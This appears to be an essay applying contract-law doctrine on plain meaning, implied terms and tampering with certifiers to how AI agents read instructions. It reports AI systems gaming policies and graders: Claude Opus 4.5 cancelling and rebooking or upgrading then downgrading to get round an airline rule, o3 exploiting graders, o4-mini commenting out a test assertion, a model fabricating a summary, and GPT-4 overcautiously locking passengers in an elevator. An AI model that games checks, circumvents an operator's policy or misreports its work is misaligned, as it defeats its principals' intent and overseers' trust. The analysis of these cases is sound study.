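American state courts disagree about what a judge may consider before deciding that a contract's words are clear. In New York, the usual example of a plain-meaning state, the judge looks at the written contract first. If it is complete and has only one reasonable meaning, neither side can use outside evidence to create doubt about that meaning. In 1990 New York's highest court considered a land sale that either side could cancel if a lawsuit over the property had not ended by a certain date. The date passed and the sellers cancelled. The buyer offered evidence that the clause was meant only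 to protect the buyer, but the court refused to consider it because the contract gave the right to both sides.

California courts look at context before deciding what a contract's words mean. In a 1968 case, a contractor had agreed to cover all loss from injury to property while it worked on a power company's turbine, and then damaged the turbine. The contractor wanted to use the parties' dealings to show that the promise covered only property belonging to third parties. The trial judge refused to consider that evidence because the contract's wording seemed plain. The state's supreme court disagreed, holding that a judge must at least consider such evidence if the words could reasonably have the meaning it supports.

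The same difference arises when an AI agent receives a one-line instruction and a folder of project notes. If the agent decides from that line alone that the meaning is plain, it will never open the folder. The California rule seems better for most AI work, since an agent can open a file in almost no time. Considering outside evidence is a bigger burden in court, where it can turn a quick ruling into a trial.

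### The case for each reading

Judges who favor the letter mainly argue that contracts should be predictable. A 99-year lease passes to people who never met the original parties and can consult only the document. If its meaning depends on a later judge's view of what is commercially sensible, nobody can safely rely on it. These judges also argue that the drafter is responsible for the words. A party who wanted a cap on the service charge could have written "up to", and adding those words afterwards takes money from a landlord who was entitled to trust the text.

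Judges may also guess badly at purposes. *Wood v Capita Insurance Services* (Newington-Bridges, 2017) quotes a lecture by Lord Sumption, who sat in both *Arnold* and *Wood*: "Judges are fond of speculating about the motives and practices of businessmen". AI systems can guess badly too. In an example from *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, GPT-4 played an elevator operator bound by Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. Earlier passengers had told it that a deadly virus was spreading and that everyone had to stay where they were. When a couple asked for the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the elevator for their safety.

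The first reason to read by purpose is that people write badly and can't foresee everything. If gaps and slips are unavoidable, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue, a strictly literal rule lets whichever party spots a mistake first benefit from it. Lord Steyn, whom Clarke quoted in *Rainy Sky*, thought that reasonable commercial people are unimpressed by "undue emphasis on niceties of language". They expect the other side to understand what a deal is for. A purposive reader can also partly answer the objection about predictability, because an absurd result surprises people at least as much as a generous interpretation does.

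For AI requests, Hodge's point about drafting seems the most useful. A user who types two lines into a chat window has not weighed each word, so it would be silly to hold them to the letter. A company's refund policy may have been through several departments, so its distinctions are more likely to be deliberate. The literal wording should therefore count for more in the policy than in the user's message.

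### Choosing between meanings

These cases suggest starting with a list of the meanings the words can have for someone in that line of work. Step one left open what a user means by "make the tests pass". It could mean repairing the code until the tests succeed, or making the test program report success by any means, including deleting the tests.

The interpreter then states the purpose in a sentence, using the text and the context. It helps to do this before looking closely at the shortcut, because it's easy to find a purpose that fits a result one already likes. Programmers write tests to find out whether their code works, so anyone who asks for passing tests presumably wants working code. If two purposes are equally plausible, purpose can't settle the question, and the more natural meaning should prevail.

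The interpreter then tests each meaning against that purpose, the other terms, and the consequences for both sides. Hodge describes this as going back and forth between the words and the results. A reading that allows deleting the tests fails, because it would leave the user with a success message and no information about the code. A test whose expected answer is wrong is a harder case. Changing the code to satisfy it would follow the instruction but make the product worse. The user's purpose favors leaving the correct code alone and reporting the faulty test, unless the context suggests that other software depends on the wrong answer.

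Finally, stop where a purposive reading would rewrite the deal. The English cases mark this point fairly well:

- If the words were open to two meanings from the start, as in *Rainy Sky*, purpose can choose between them.
- If the words were visibly broken when someone wrote them, and a reader can see both the mistake and the repair, purpose can correct them. The claim form was such a case. Erdős Problem #728 is similar, since an open problem with a one-line answer has probably lost a condition.
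- If the words made sense when written and have merely worked out badly, as in *Arnold*, the reader has to follow them. The requester can change the wording for next time.

Sometimes two clear instructions conflict. The authority of whoever gave each instruction then matters more than its purpose. For example, an airline's customer service agent has to follow the airline's policy over a customer's wishes, however sympathetic the customer is.

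### The airline ticket

Under the τ²-bench airline policy, agents could not modify basic economy flights. Besides the cabin upgrade, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes a second way Claude Opus 4.5 got around this rule. The model would cancel the customer's reservation and book a new one for the desired dates, reasoning that this was not a "modification". Both workarounds appeared without prompting and persisted across several versions of the model during training.

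The rule can be read in at least three ways. The narrowest reading is that an agent may not change the flights on a booking while it is in basic economy. The broadest is that a customer who bought basic economy may not end up on different flights by any means. A commercial reading falls between the two, in which customers can't have flexibility at the basic economy price but may buy it by moving to a fare that includes it.

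Airlines generally charge less for restricted tickets because the buyer gives up the freedom to change plans. If the restriction exists to make customers pay for that freedom, the upgrade route is easy to defend. In the reasoning that Anthropic quotes, Claude included "paying the difference" in its plan. The customer gets a flight on a day when they can travel, and the airline gets its usual price for a changeable ticket. The policy also let basic economy passengers change cabin, which made the flight change possible. On this argument, the launch announcement was right to call the solution legitimate.

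The airline's best reply is that the rule makes customers pay for flexibility before they know whether they will need it. Suppose a changeable ticket costs $100 more and one passenger in ten eventually needs to change. If passengers must decide when they book, ten cautious passengers pay $1,000 between them. If they can wait, only the one whose plans change pays, and the airline collects $100. A rule against changing basic economy flights protects those advance sales, and the airline loses them if its agent tells every customer about the upgrade route. The system card describes the behavior as a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions, which somewhat favors the airline's side.

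The argument about advance sales is good, but it relies on a guess about the airline's purpose, and the permission to upgrade later counts against that guess. The policy also has separate rules for changing flights and changing cabins, which suggests that its author had thought about both. The upgrade is therefore better classed as a legitimate shortcut, provided that the customer stays in the higher cabin. The call is close, and one sentence in the policy limiting upgrades to travel on the original flights would reverse it.

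Moving the customer back to basic economy afterwards, however, is a specification violation. If the airline refunds the difference, the customer has changed flights at no extra cost and the upgrade has served only to get past the rule. This is acceptable only on the narrowest meaning, and on that meaning the rule hardly prohibits anything, since anyone can avoid it with two extra steps.

Whether cancelling and rebooking is legitimate depends on who bears the cost of the old fare. The airline cannot object if the customer gives up that fare and buys a new ticket. If the agent refunds the fare when the policy gives no right to a refund, it has breached the cancellation rules, whatever "modification" means. If the policy does allow a refund, the customer may cancel and then buy any ticket on sale, although a refund available to everyone would leave the ban on changes with little effect.

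Anthropic thinks Claude acted out of empathy. When a simulated customer needed to reschedule after a death in the family, Claude's reasoning included the words "This is heartbreaking". Empathy might be a good reason to ask the airline for an exception, but it isn't evidence of what the airline's rule means. Claude also read the customer's request by its purpose, which was to travel on another day, and looked for any way to achieve it, but it read the airline's policy by its letter. A reader who chooses a method for each document based on the result it gives can justify almost any conclusion.

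We can't answer the question from the benchmark's scores. Opus 4.5 rose from 70.1 to 87.8 percent on the corrected airline tasks, but that gain doesn't measure how often it used a loophole, because it partly reflects repairs to other faults. Two other Claude models also improved, Sonnet 4.5 from 70 to 77.4 percent and Opus 4.1 from 63 to 77.9. Anthropic advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models or to measure how well they follow policies.

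When Anthropic reworded the policy to say that the intent was to prevent any path to a modification, not only direct ones, the model stopped using the loopholes. The new wording both explained the airline's purpose and banned every other route, so the test doesn't show whether the explanation alone would have been enough. Models don't always respond so well to added instructions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that they barely changed how often OpenAI's o3 exploited its graders (see step four).

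The result gives some support to both verdicts. The airline could have prevented the dispute with one sentence, which favors holding it to what it wrote. But the model could evidently apply the broad meaning easily, so an operator might reasonably ask why the model did not at least raise that reading. Anthropic puts the burden on drafters, advising businesses to write policies precisely, especially if they want to prevent an outcome and not just a particular method.

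### Telling a model how to read

An operator can also choose the method of reading in advance. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* tested how this choice affects models' judgments of whether a rule has been followed. The study used 56 rules from Anthropic's published principles for Claude, along with real conversations between users and a chatbot. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each judged whether a response complied with a rule.

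With no guidance on how to read the rules, the judges often disagreed. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge differed from the others in more than half of the conversations. For some rules, including one requiring responses to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 percent of conversations.

The researchers then compared these unguided verdicts with verdicts under two instructions, one to read a rule narrowly and literally, and one to read it broadly, in line with its purpose. They looked only at conversations where the two instructions led to opposite verdicts. On average, all five models' unguided verdicts leaned toward the broad reading. But most models read a rule about being ethical and avoiding toxicity narrowly, while the broad reading dominated for a rule about existential risks to humanity. So when a developer doesn't specify how to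 read the rules, the way a model reads them varies from rule to rule.

In the main experiment, the researchers used 5,000 conversations to test the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. Each judge worked under thirteen conditions: no guidance, the narrow and broad instructions, and ten more specific instructions adapted from canons of construction, the rules of thumb that courts use to interpret statutes. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which for a yes-or-no verdict is 0 when all judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. With five judges, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97. On all five rules, average entropy was at or near its highest when the judges had no guidance. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement about the rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

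Rewriting the rules reduced disagreement even more. In this experiment, one judge model applied twelve methods of reading to each of five other rules, while a second model revised the wording to make the verdicts agree more. Rewording a rule about minimizing long-term risks to humanity as "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks" reduced its entropy from 0.337 to 0.016.

Another revision shows that making a rule clearer can also change what it requires. The original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty, and the new one required that they "not promote or condone" it. Entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027, and most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But a response that never mentions torture satisfies the new rule and arguably breaks the old one.

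These experiments concerned general principles for chatbots, and the results may differ for business policies. They also measured agreement between judges, which the researchers acknowledge does not guarantee that a reading matches what the rule's author intended. For example, five judges told to read the airline's policy literally might all approve the upgrade followed by the downgrade.

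## Step three: supply what went without saying

Some limits on a job are not in the instructions under any reading. The physicists whose controller put their fusion reactor under strain had written nothing about coils. Courts fill such gaps by implying terms. A term implied in fact applies to one particular contract, and a court infers it from what the parties wrote and the circumstances they both knew.

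The standard example is *The Moorcock* (1889). A steamship's owner had agreed to unload it at a wharf on the Thames, where both sides knew it would rest on the riverbed at low tide. It did, and the uneven ground damaged the hull. The agreement had no term about the riverbed, but the court held that the wharf's owners had undertaken to take reasonable care that the berth was safe. Without that undertaking the deal would have been unworkable, because a berth that might wreck the ship was no use to its owner. Lord Justice Bowen wrote that the implied term gave the transaction the "business efficacy" that both sides must have intended, and the business efficacy test is named after his phrase.

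The officious bystander test comes from an essay by Lord Justice MacKinnon, who quoted it in *Shirlaw v Southern Foundries* (1939). He imagined a busybody interrupting the negotiations to suggest writing the term down. If both parties would "testily suppress him" with "Oh, of course", the term goes without saying and the court will imply it.

### One term refused, another supplied

In 1964 the shire of Hastings, in Victoria, Australia, agreed to charge a BP company reduced rates (a local property tax) on a new oil refinery for more than forty years. At the end of 1969 BP reorganized and moved the refinery to another company in its group. The council treated the agreement as finished, and a court held that the new company couldn't claim the reduced rates. BP then put the original company back in the refinery as a tenant and asked for the reduced rates again. The council billed it $154,960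 instead of about $50,000. The Victorian courts agreed with the council, finding an implied term that the agreement would end if the original company ever left the site.

BP appealed to the Privy Council, a court in London that heard final appeals from parts of the Commonwealth. Giving the majority's judgment in *BP Refinery v Hastings*, Lord Simon (1977) listed five conditions for implying a term, which may overlap:

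1. It must be reasonable and equitable.
2. The contract must need it for business efficacy. If the deal works without the term, a court implies nothing.
3. It must go without saying.
4. Someone must be able to state it clearly.
5. It must be consistent with the express terms.

The council's term failed the first condition. BP had spent enormous sums on a plant it could not move, and the term would have given it five and a half years of reduced rates instead of forty. If a bystander had suggested the term in 1964, BP would have answered "Of course not", and Simon doubted that the council would have answered differently.

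The term also would not have fixed the real fault in the agreement. The rates rose with the amount "the Company" spent on the refinery, so BP could keep them low by having a sister company do the spending. Because the original company could stay on the site throughout, a rule about who occupied it would not have helped the council.

Simon implied a different term. If BP transferred its rights to another company in which its Australian holding company had at least a 30 percent stake, "the Company" would mean that new company. A related agreement between BP and the state government already used this definition, and the council's agreement referred to that document. The term filled the gap for both sides and met all five conditions.

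The council was right that the agreement had a gap, but wrong about which term filled it. A requester can make the same mistake by pointing to something missing from a prompt and proposing, after seeing the result, the one term that would make the AI system's shortcut a violation. Each proposed term has to pass the tests on its own.

### Reasonable is not enough

Lord Hoffmann (2009), in *Attorney General of Belize & Ors v Belize Telecom Ltd & Anor*, tried to reduce the five conditions to a single question. The case concerned a privatized telephone company with eight directors. A shareholder who held a special share and ordinary shares worth at least 37.5 percent of the company's capital could appoint two of them, and only such a shareholder could remove those two. An investor bought the shares with borrowed money, appointed the two directors, and defaulted within a year. The government took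 back many of the shares, which left nobody with the required holding. The investor's side argued that the two directors could stay until they resigned, died or became disqualified.

Hoffmann ruled that the directors had lost their seats, because the company's rules matched seats on the board to stakes in the company, and directors who represented no stake made no sense. He said the court's only question was what the document, read as a whole against its background, would reasonably be understood to mean. Business efficacy, the bystander and the rest of Simon's list were different ways of putting that question. A court can't add a term to make a document fairer. Hoffmann also warned that when a document does not provide for an event, the usual inference is that nothing is to happen, and any loss "lies where it falls".

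The UK Supreme Court's *Marks and Spencer plc v BNP Paribas Services Trust Company (Jersey) Limited* (2015) shows how much unfairness a court will tolerate. Marks and Spencer rented office floors in London and paid rent three months in advance. Its lease of one floor allowed it to leave on January 24, 2012, if it owed no rent and paid a further £919,800, equal to a year's basic rent. It paid the full quarter's rent in December, paid the exit fee in January, and left. Sixty of the 91 days covered by the December payment fell after the lease had ended, and Marks and Spencer wanted the rent for those days back, including about £150,000 of basic rent.

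The court unanimously refused the refund, although a refund seems fair because the landlord had been paid for two months in which the tenant had no right to be there. Neither the common law nor statute divides rent paid in advance according to time, and the people who draft commercial leases know this, so the absence of a refund clause in a full, professionally drafted lease suggested that no refund was due. Marks and Spencer objected that it would have owed only part of the December rent if it had paid the exit fee a few weeks sooner. The court answered that an anomaly does not make a contract unworkable or absurd.

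In *Marks and Spencer Plc v BNP Paribas Securities Services Trust Company*, Lord Neuberger held in the leading judgment that an implied term must be either necessary for business efficacy or so obvious that it goes without saying. He thought a term would rarely pass only one of these tests. A term does not qualify just because it seems fair, or even because the parties would have agreed to it if someone had suggested it. According to a digest of the case, he added that the test concerns reasonable people in the parties' position when they made the contract, not the actual parties, and that the bystander's question needs careful wording. He also said that the term need not be absolutely necessary, and it is enough that the contract would lack "commercial or practical coherence" without it.

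Courts and commentators disagree about how much of Hoffmann's single question survives. Neuberger called Hoffmann's remarks a "characteristically inspired discussion rather than authoritative guidance", which *The Supreme Court re-frames the modern law of implied terms*, in Lloyd's Shipping & Trade Law, interprets as a return to the strict test. Petrenko and Sutherland (2016), in *Back on the buses*, report that the judges were divided over the earlier case's authority. Singapore's highest court had already declined to follow that case in 2012, but McLauchlan, in *Construction and Implication*, defended it and noted that English and New Zealand courts had accepted it. McCunn (2016), in *Belize It or Not*, considers the 2015 decision a step backwards. She argues that separating implied terms from interpretation and returning to the traditional tests risks making the law incoherent.

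The disagreement probably changes few results. Hoffmann also refused to imply terms merely because they were reasonable, and a board with two irremovable directors arguably lacks practical coherence on Neuberger's test too. The stricter wording is safer for judging AI systems, because a disappointed requester can easily persuade themselves that any preference they hold is part of what the request "meant", but will find it harder to argue that the request was incoherent without it. But Hoffmann was right that a term need not be obvious at first glance. A limit that follows from how two parts of a large program interact may become obvious to everyone only after ten minutes of explanation.

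Courts are most reluctant to add terms to a written contract that looks complete. A two-line prompt does not look complete, so an unstated limit should be easier to establish there than in a commercial lease. By default, though, the performer may still use any method the request doesn't rule out. Otherwise no unforeseen route could ever be legitimate, because the requester could not have mentioned it.

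### Terms that come with the type of job

Courts also imply some terms regardless of what the particular parties had in mind. McCunn describes these terms, known as terms implied in law, as default rules for every contract of a certain type. In *Liverpool City Council v Irwin* (1976), the House of Lords held that the landlord of a block of flats was responsible for repairing and lighting the shared parts of the building. The duty of good faith and the implied term against cheating, which step four covers, also attach to a type of contract.

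No court has drawn up default rules for AI tasks, but a developer's published principles serve a similar purpose because they apply to every request the model receives unless someone with authority changes them.

Custom can also supply unstated terms. In 1893 the US Supreme Court held that the rules of the New York Cotton Exchange formed part of the contracts for future delivery made there. Programmers have customs too, such as keeping passwords out of shared code, and a coding agent should follow them without being told. But people often claim customs that turn out not to exist, or that only one side follows. Arbel and Hoffman cite research suggesting that even close-knit groups of merchants may not have consistent trade usages. They also mention a dispute between an Orthodox cantor and a Miami Beach hotel over whether a Passover booking obliged the hotel to hold a second Seder. Orthodox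 and Reform practice differ on this point.

The source of a term determines what evidence can support it. Evidence for a custom or a default rule comes from how people handle other jobs of the same kind. A term implied in fact has to come from the particular request and its background.

### The robot and the vase

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from earlier research on AI accidents. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. When it starts work in a real room, a vase of water stands on its learned route. Nothing in its reward concerns vases, so it knocks the vase over. A human mover paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though it wasn't in the room when the customer hired her and nobody mentioned it.

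The tests explain why the human is right. Suppose a bystander had asked, when the customer hired the mover, "Should she take reasonable care not to break things that get in her way?" Both would have said "of course". The term is fair, easy to state, and consistent with everything they agreed. Business efficacy is less clear, because the boxes reach the other side whether or not the vase survives. One can reply that paying someone to tidy a room and wreck its contents lacks practical coherence, but the term doesn't need that argument, since obviousness is enough under Neuberger's version. (A court might not need the bystander either, because the law generally implies a duty of reasonable care into contracts for services.)

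The wording of the question matters, as Neuberger warned. If the bystander had asked whether the mover must never break anything, she would have started negotiating about accidents.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield then consider a version in which the contract sets a time limit that the mover can't meet without knocking over the vase. A term requiring her to protect the vase even if this makes her late would contradict the deadline, so it fails the fifth condition. But a term allowing her to smash it isn't obvious either. The customer might prefer late boxes to a broken vase, and the mover might reply that the customer should have cleared the room. Only the duty of reasonable care remains, and it still requires her to lift the vase out of the way or telephone the customer if she can. A robot that broke the vase without trying either would violate the request. If it had exhausted the alternatives,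 the implied term would no longer settle whether breaking the vase was a violation.

In another version, the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, and nobody cares about broken vases. If the bystander asked whether the mover should lose time going around the vase, both sides would say "of course not", so the implied term no longer applies and the direct route is a legitimate shortcut. The term applies again if the vase is sacred and the people who need treatment believe that breaking it will anger the gods and make recovery less likely. The mover need not share this belief, because the term depends on what both sides understood about the job.

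Because of these variations, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that a general instruction such as "minimize your impact on the environment" could replace implied terms. It would protect the vase even in the emergency, when nobody wants it protected. They think a robot needs to predict what the surrounding community would condemn, as people do. Courts apply a somewhat different test, since they consider reasonable people in the position of these two parties. A community may disapprove of many things that a particular customer never made part of the job. Under both tests, some obligations are too unreasonable to imply. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of requiring a mover to finish the job after the customer has locked her out.

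### A request for a faster report

In an invented example, a finance manager writes to a coding agent, "The monthly sales report takes forty seconds to open. Please speed it up." The report shows sales for the last completed month, but the software searches seven years of orders to produce it. The agent has full access to the database.

One shortcut is to delete the old orders, which leaves less to search. Another is to use a cache, a stored copy of the finished report that opens immediately. A reviewer might also complain that the agent didn't write automated tests for its changes. The table shows whether each of the three corresponding terms meets Simon's conditions.

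| Condition | "Do not delete sales records" | "Do not use a cache" | "Write automated tests" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable and equitable | Yes | Arguably | Yes |
| Necessary for business efficacy | Yes: speed is worthless if it costs the company its records | No: the report works with a cache | No: the report works without them |
| Goes without saying | Yes | No | No |
| Capable of clear expression | Yes | Yes | Yes |
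| Consistent with the express terms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Implied | Not implied | Not implied |

The agent that deletes the orders has therefore violated the request, even though the report opens in a second and last month's totals are correct. The agent that caches the report has taken a legitimate shortcut. The manager may have pictured a cleverer search, but had no reason to care how the report got faster. (Caching raises different issues in optimization benchmarks, which a later section covers.)

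A conscientious reviewer is most likely to go wrong on the third term, which would require tests. Tests are good practice, and the manager might well have agreed to them if asked, but Marks and Spencer lost with the same kind of argument. If the company's guidelines required tests and the agent had those guidelines, the term would be express.

Small changes in the facts can change which shortcuts are legitimate. Suppose the slow page shows warehouse stock, and sales staff use it to promise deliveries. With a cache that updates once a day, they would sell goods that are already gone. The implied term is that the figures must be current enough for that use. This still allows caches, such as one that updates after every sale. An implied term should address the harm and leave the performer free to choose how to avoid it.

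The manager also cannot insist on an exact limit, such as figures no more than five minutes old, because one minute or ten would be equally plausible. In *Trollope & Colls* (1973), the House of Lords refused to imply a term into a building contract partly because at least four different terms could have filled the gap.

The ban on deletion also has limits. The agent may remove a temporary table it created. If the manager had written that the company no longer needed orders more than five years old, a blanket ban would contradict that express permission, so the implied term would protect only newer orders.

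### Can readers recover a missing term?

All of this assumes that a performer can work out what a request leaves unstated. Arbel and Hoffman's masking experiment, introduced earlier, is the most direct test of that ability so far. Its main part used three contracts from court files, chosen because language models were unlikely to have seen them in training. For each contract, readers chose among four outcomes of a dispute that the hidden clause would settle, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

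In the first dispute, a musician cancelled a concert after a fall, and his agency still wanted its commission. The hidden clause gave the agency its commission unless it had been grossly negligent. In the second, an injured worker hired lawyers and settled with his employer the next day without telling them. The hidden clause entitled the lawyers to their full percentage. In the third, a tea company forecast that it would need 110,000 extra bottles, then refused to take them after the manufacturer had made them. The hidden clause let the manufacturer charge for stock it had made based on a forecast.

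The readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges with a median of 18.5 years in practice, and six language models, each run twenty times. The public's exact score was 55 percent and the lawyers' was 59 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Results varied widely by contract. The public scored 71 percent on the lawyers' fee but only 32 percent on the musician, and the lawyers did worse than everyone else on the bottles. Many lawyers assumed that only a signed purchase order could oblige the tea company to pay, which is probably normal in the industry but was not the arrangement in this contract.

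A follow-up question asked about the details of the hidden clause, such as what would make the agency lose its commission. About 26 percent of the human readers and 54 percent of the models answered both questions correctly. In 84 runs on one contract, the models correctly said that the tea company must pay for the bottles, but they got the price wrong every time. They nearly always chose the price listed prominently at the start of the contract.

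Arbel and Hoffman ran the test again without the contracts to find out where the models' answers came from. Accuracy fell only from 88 to 68 percent. It didn't fall at all on the bottles and the lawyers' fee, but it dropped almost to chance on the musician's contract. When they rewrote the contracts to favor the opposite side, accuracy fell to 60 percent. They estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one third from the wording of the particular contract.

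The models scored about as well, 87 percent, on a further 119 commercial contracts, most of them filed in 2026. They were right 94 percent of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual market or legal rule, but only 60 percent when it departed from that rule. All six models missed the same five contracts, including a license that let the licensee pass its rights to anyone without asking. Arbel and Hoffman call the 60 percent figure suggestive, because a model decided which clauses counted as unusual. They also point out that 60 percent is higher than any human group's score, but the human readers never saw those 119 contracts.

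The experiment answers one criticism of Arbel and Hoffman's earlier work on using language models to interpret contracts. James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein had objected that no experiment could show such methods to be correct, since there is "no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". A hidden clause supplies a ground truth because the parties signed it, but only for terms that parties wrote down. Such terms may leave traces elsewhere in a document. In the musician's contract, for example, another section stated that a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission. Arbel and Hoffman accept that their method offers little guidance on gaps where the parties disagreed or wanted no court to step in.

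Other critics doubt the models' reliability. Jonathan Choi found that their legal judgments change with the phrasing of the prompt and the choice of model. Arbel and Hoffman reply that people vary at least as much, and that the six models they tested mostly gave the same answers. But the models also tended to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. An operator who asks a second model to check the first one's guess about an unstated limit therefore gets less protection than from two independent opinions.

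If a model can usually predict an ordinary commercial term it hasn't been shown, as in the experiment, its developer can't plausibly argue that the model can't infer ordinary unstated limits, such as leaving the sales records alone. The 60 percent figure limits this argument. A requester with an unusual requirement should state it, both because models will often guess the usual rule instead and because an unusual requirement rarely goes without saying.

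However, a term can be predictable without being implied. The models were predicting what the parties had agreed, and under *Marks and Spencer* a term is not implied merely because the parties would have agreed to it. Almost half of the public's answers about these clauses were wrong, which suggests the clauses were not obvious, at least to people outside those trades. A model that treated every probable preference as binding would reject many legitimate shortcuts, including the cached report.

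The test was also easier than a real job. A typical prompt is much shorter than a contract, so a model has to rely mostly on general expectations, as it did when the contracts were missing. The readers in the experiment knew that a clause was missing, saw where it belonged, and had four answers to choose from. A coding agent has to notice by itself, halfway through the work, that it needs to decide whether it may delete old orders, and then act on its decision.

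## Step four: check for interference with the grader

Hardly anyone who gives an AI system a task tells it not to tamper with the program that scores the result. This implied term easily passes the officious bystander test, since both sides would say "of course" if someone suggested it. Violations are harder to recognize, because tampering and a clever solution can produce the same score.

Suppose a company orders a program that sorts a million records in under a second, and checks its speed with a timer. One AI system notices that the records arrive almost in order and picks a method that is fast on nearly sorted data. Another makes the timer stop early. The timer records half a second for both. The first system met the requirement in an unexpected way, while the second interfered with the company's check. Timing both programs again with a separate stopwatch will show the difference.

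Scoring the work again with a fresh copy of the grader doesn't catch every violation. The robot arm that flipped the Lego block would earn its reward again from a new copy of the reward function, because it hadn't changed the function. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading code before it made up a summary, but it didn't change the code. Both systems failed to do the work, which the first three steps cover. This step checks only whether the score still depends on the work in the way the requester arranged.

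### The architect's certificate

Many building contracts have their own grader, an architect who inspects the work and signs a certificate that obliges the owner to pay the builder. In *H. M. Hughes Co. v. Sapphire Realty Co.* (1962), the owner refused to make a final payment of $100,383.90 that architects had certified. The New York Court of Appeals held, by four votes to three, that the certificate settled the matter unless the owner could show fraud or mistake.

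The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania applied the fraud exception to a Philadelphia builder's claim in *Zimmerman v. Marymor* (1927). Zimmerman had agreed to build six brick stores for $11,200. The architect certified that the last $5,200 was due, and Zimmerman sued on the certificate. According to the owners' evidence, the mortar was little more than wet sand, the roofs let in enough water to undermine the walls, and some of the walls fell before the job was done. The owners hired others to finish the stores for $4,200.

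There was also evidence that Zimmerman and the architect were partners. Zimmerman was an insurance agent who had never worked as a builder, and the architect seemed to be running the job, even hiring some of the workmen. The court held that collusion of this kind would nullify the certificate whatever its wording. The trial judge had therefore been right to let the jury decide whether Zimmerman had performed the contract, and the jury found for the owners.

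The New York certificate was binding because the parties had agreed that it would be. Requesters rarely promise to accept whatever an automatic test approves, so a test score starts out weaker than an architect's certificate, and even the certificate isn't binding if there was collusion. Because of the collusion, the jury had to consider the building itself, but the collusion did not prove that Zimmerman's walls were bad. If an AI system has tampered with its grader, someone likewise has to examine the work, but the tampering is a violation even if the work turns out to be good.

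Owners can interfere too. A standard Singapore building contract, considered by the Singapore Court of Appeal (2015), allows quick enforcement of certified sums only "in the absence of fraud or improper pressure or interference by either party". The Superior Court of Pennsylvania (1915) discussed a case in which a builder recovered the balance of the price without a certificate by proving that the architect had colluded with the owners to withhold it. A requester who rigs a test to fail good work is in no better position than an AI system that rigs one to pass bad work.

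### When one side stops the test

Sometimes a party prevents the check from happening. *Mackay v Dick*, a Scottish case that reached the House of Lords in 1881, concerned a steam-powered digging machine for building a railway. According to the law firm Candey's *No Doctrine of Deemed Fulfilment in English Law*, the buyer would pay the agreed price if the machine could dig 350 cubic yards of clay a day on a properly opened-up face. The buyer never gave it a proper trial, and the Lords made him pay anyway. Lord Watson reasoned that because the buyer had wrongly prevented the test, the law should treat the machine as having passed.

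The UK Supreme Court rejected that reasoning for English law in November 2025, in a dispute over three oil tankers. The buyers owed deposits of 10 percent once special accounts were open, but they failed to supply the documents needed to open them. The sellers ended the contracts and claimed the $4.94 million in deposits as though the accounts had been opened. According to Clifford Chance's *Supreme Court rules no deemed fulfilment of conditions precedent in English law* (2025), the court refused to treat an unfulfilled condition as fulfilled. The sellers could claim compensation for the breach, but probably only a token sum, because the case proceeded on the assumption that the tankers had risen in value above the agreed price.

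The court pointed out that people may break a contract, pay compensation and keep any remaining profit, so the old maxim that nobody may profit from their own wrong is weaker than it sounds. *Mackay v Dick* is still good authority for a duty to cooperate in getting the contract performed, as Hausfeld's *King Crude* notes. A requester who withholds the files that a test needs can't complain that the system never passed it.

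An AI system that disables a check also prevents a test, but it gains by looking successful. When o4-mini commented out the assertion in CAISI's bug-fixing task, the assertion could no longer fail, so the absence of a failure didn't show that the keys and values had stopped overlapping. The English approach suits such cases because a disabled check has no result, and recording a pass or a fail would invent one. An evaluator may still score every such run as zero to discourage tampering, provided that readers know the zero is a penalty. But the English tolerance of profitable breach doesn't carry over, because it assumes that whoever breaks the contract will pay compensation, and an AI system can't.

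### Good faith and its limits

American law has a broader rule. Section 205 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a non-binding summary of contract law that courts often follow, gives every party a duty of good faith and fair dealing in performing and enforcing the contract. Feinman (2014) explains that the official comments emphasize faithfulness to the parties' common purpose and justified expectations. The comments list "evasion of the spirit of the bargain" and interference with the other party's performance among the kinds of bad faith.

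Sincerity is not a complete defense. Newman's 1997 Michigan Bar Journal article quotes the comment that a party can violate the duty "even though the actor believes his conduct to be justified". Eisenberg's *Foundational Principles of Contract Law* (2018) likewise treats an honest belief that one acted properly as necessary but not sufficient.

The duty also binds a party who controls the check. LexisNexis' *The Implied Covenant of Good Faith and Fair Dealing* gives the example of a lender with the right to cancel a loan if it finds an environmental study of the property unacceptable. If the study found no problems and the lender cancels anyway, it may be in breach. Similarly, a requester who reserves the right to reject unsatisfactory work must have a genuine complaint about the work to reject it.

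But good faith is too vague to decide many disputes about shortcuts. MacMahon (2015) calls the meaning of the duty "notoriously unclear", and English law has no general duty of good faith. A critic could say that almost any unwelcome shortcut evades the spirit of a request. Claude's cabin upgrade arguably did, but the airline's permission to change cabins counts in the upgrade's favor. A judge who went straight to good faith would skip reading the policy. Judging interference with the grader requires only a small part of the doctrine, and English judges reach the same result through a specific implied term.

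### Edge-sorting

Punto banco is a form of baccarat in which gamblers bet on which of two hands, labeled "player" and "banker", will come closer to nine. It is normally a game of pure chance in which the casino has an advantage of a little over 1 percent. Phil Ivey, a professional gambler, played it for two days in August 2012 at Crockfords, a London casino, and won about £7.7 million. The UK Supreme Court's *Ivey (Appellant) v Genting Casinos (UK) Ltd t/a Crockfords (Respondent)* (2017) describes how he did it.

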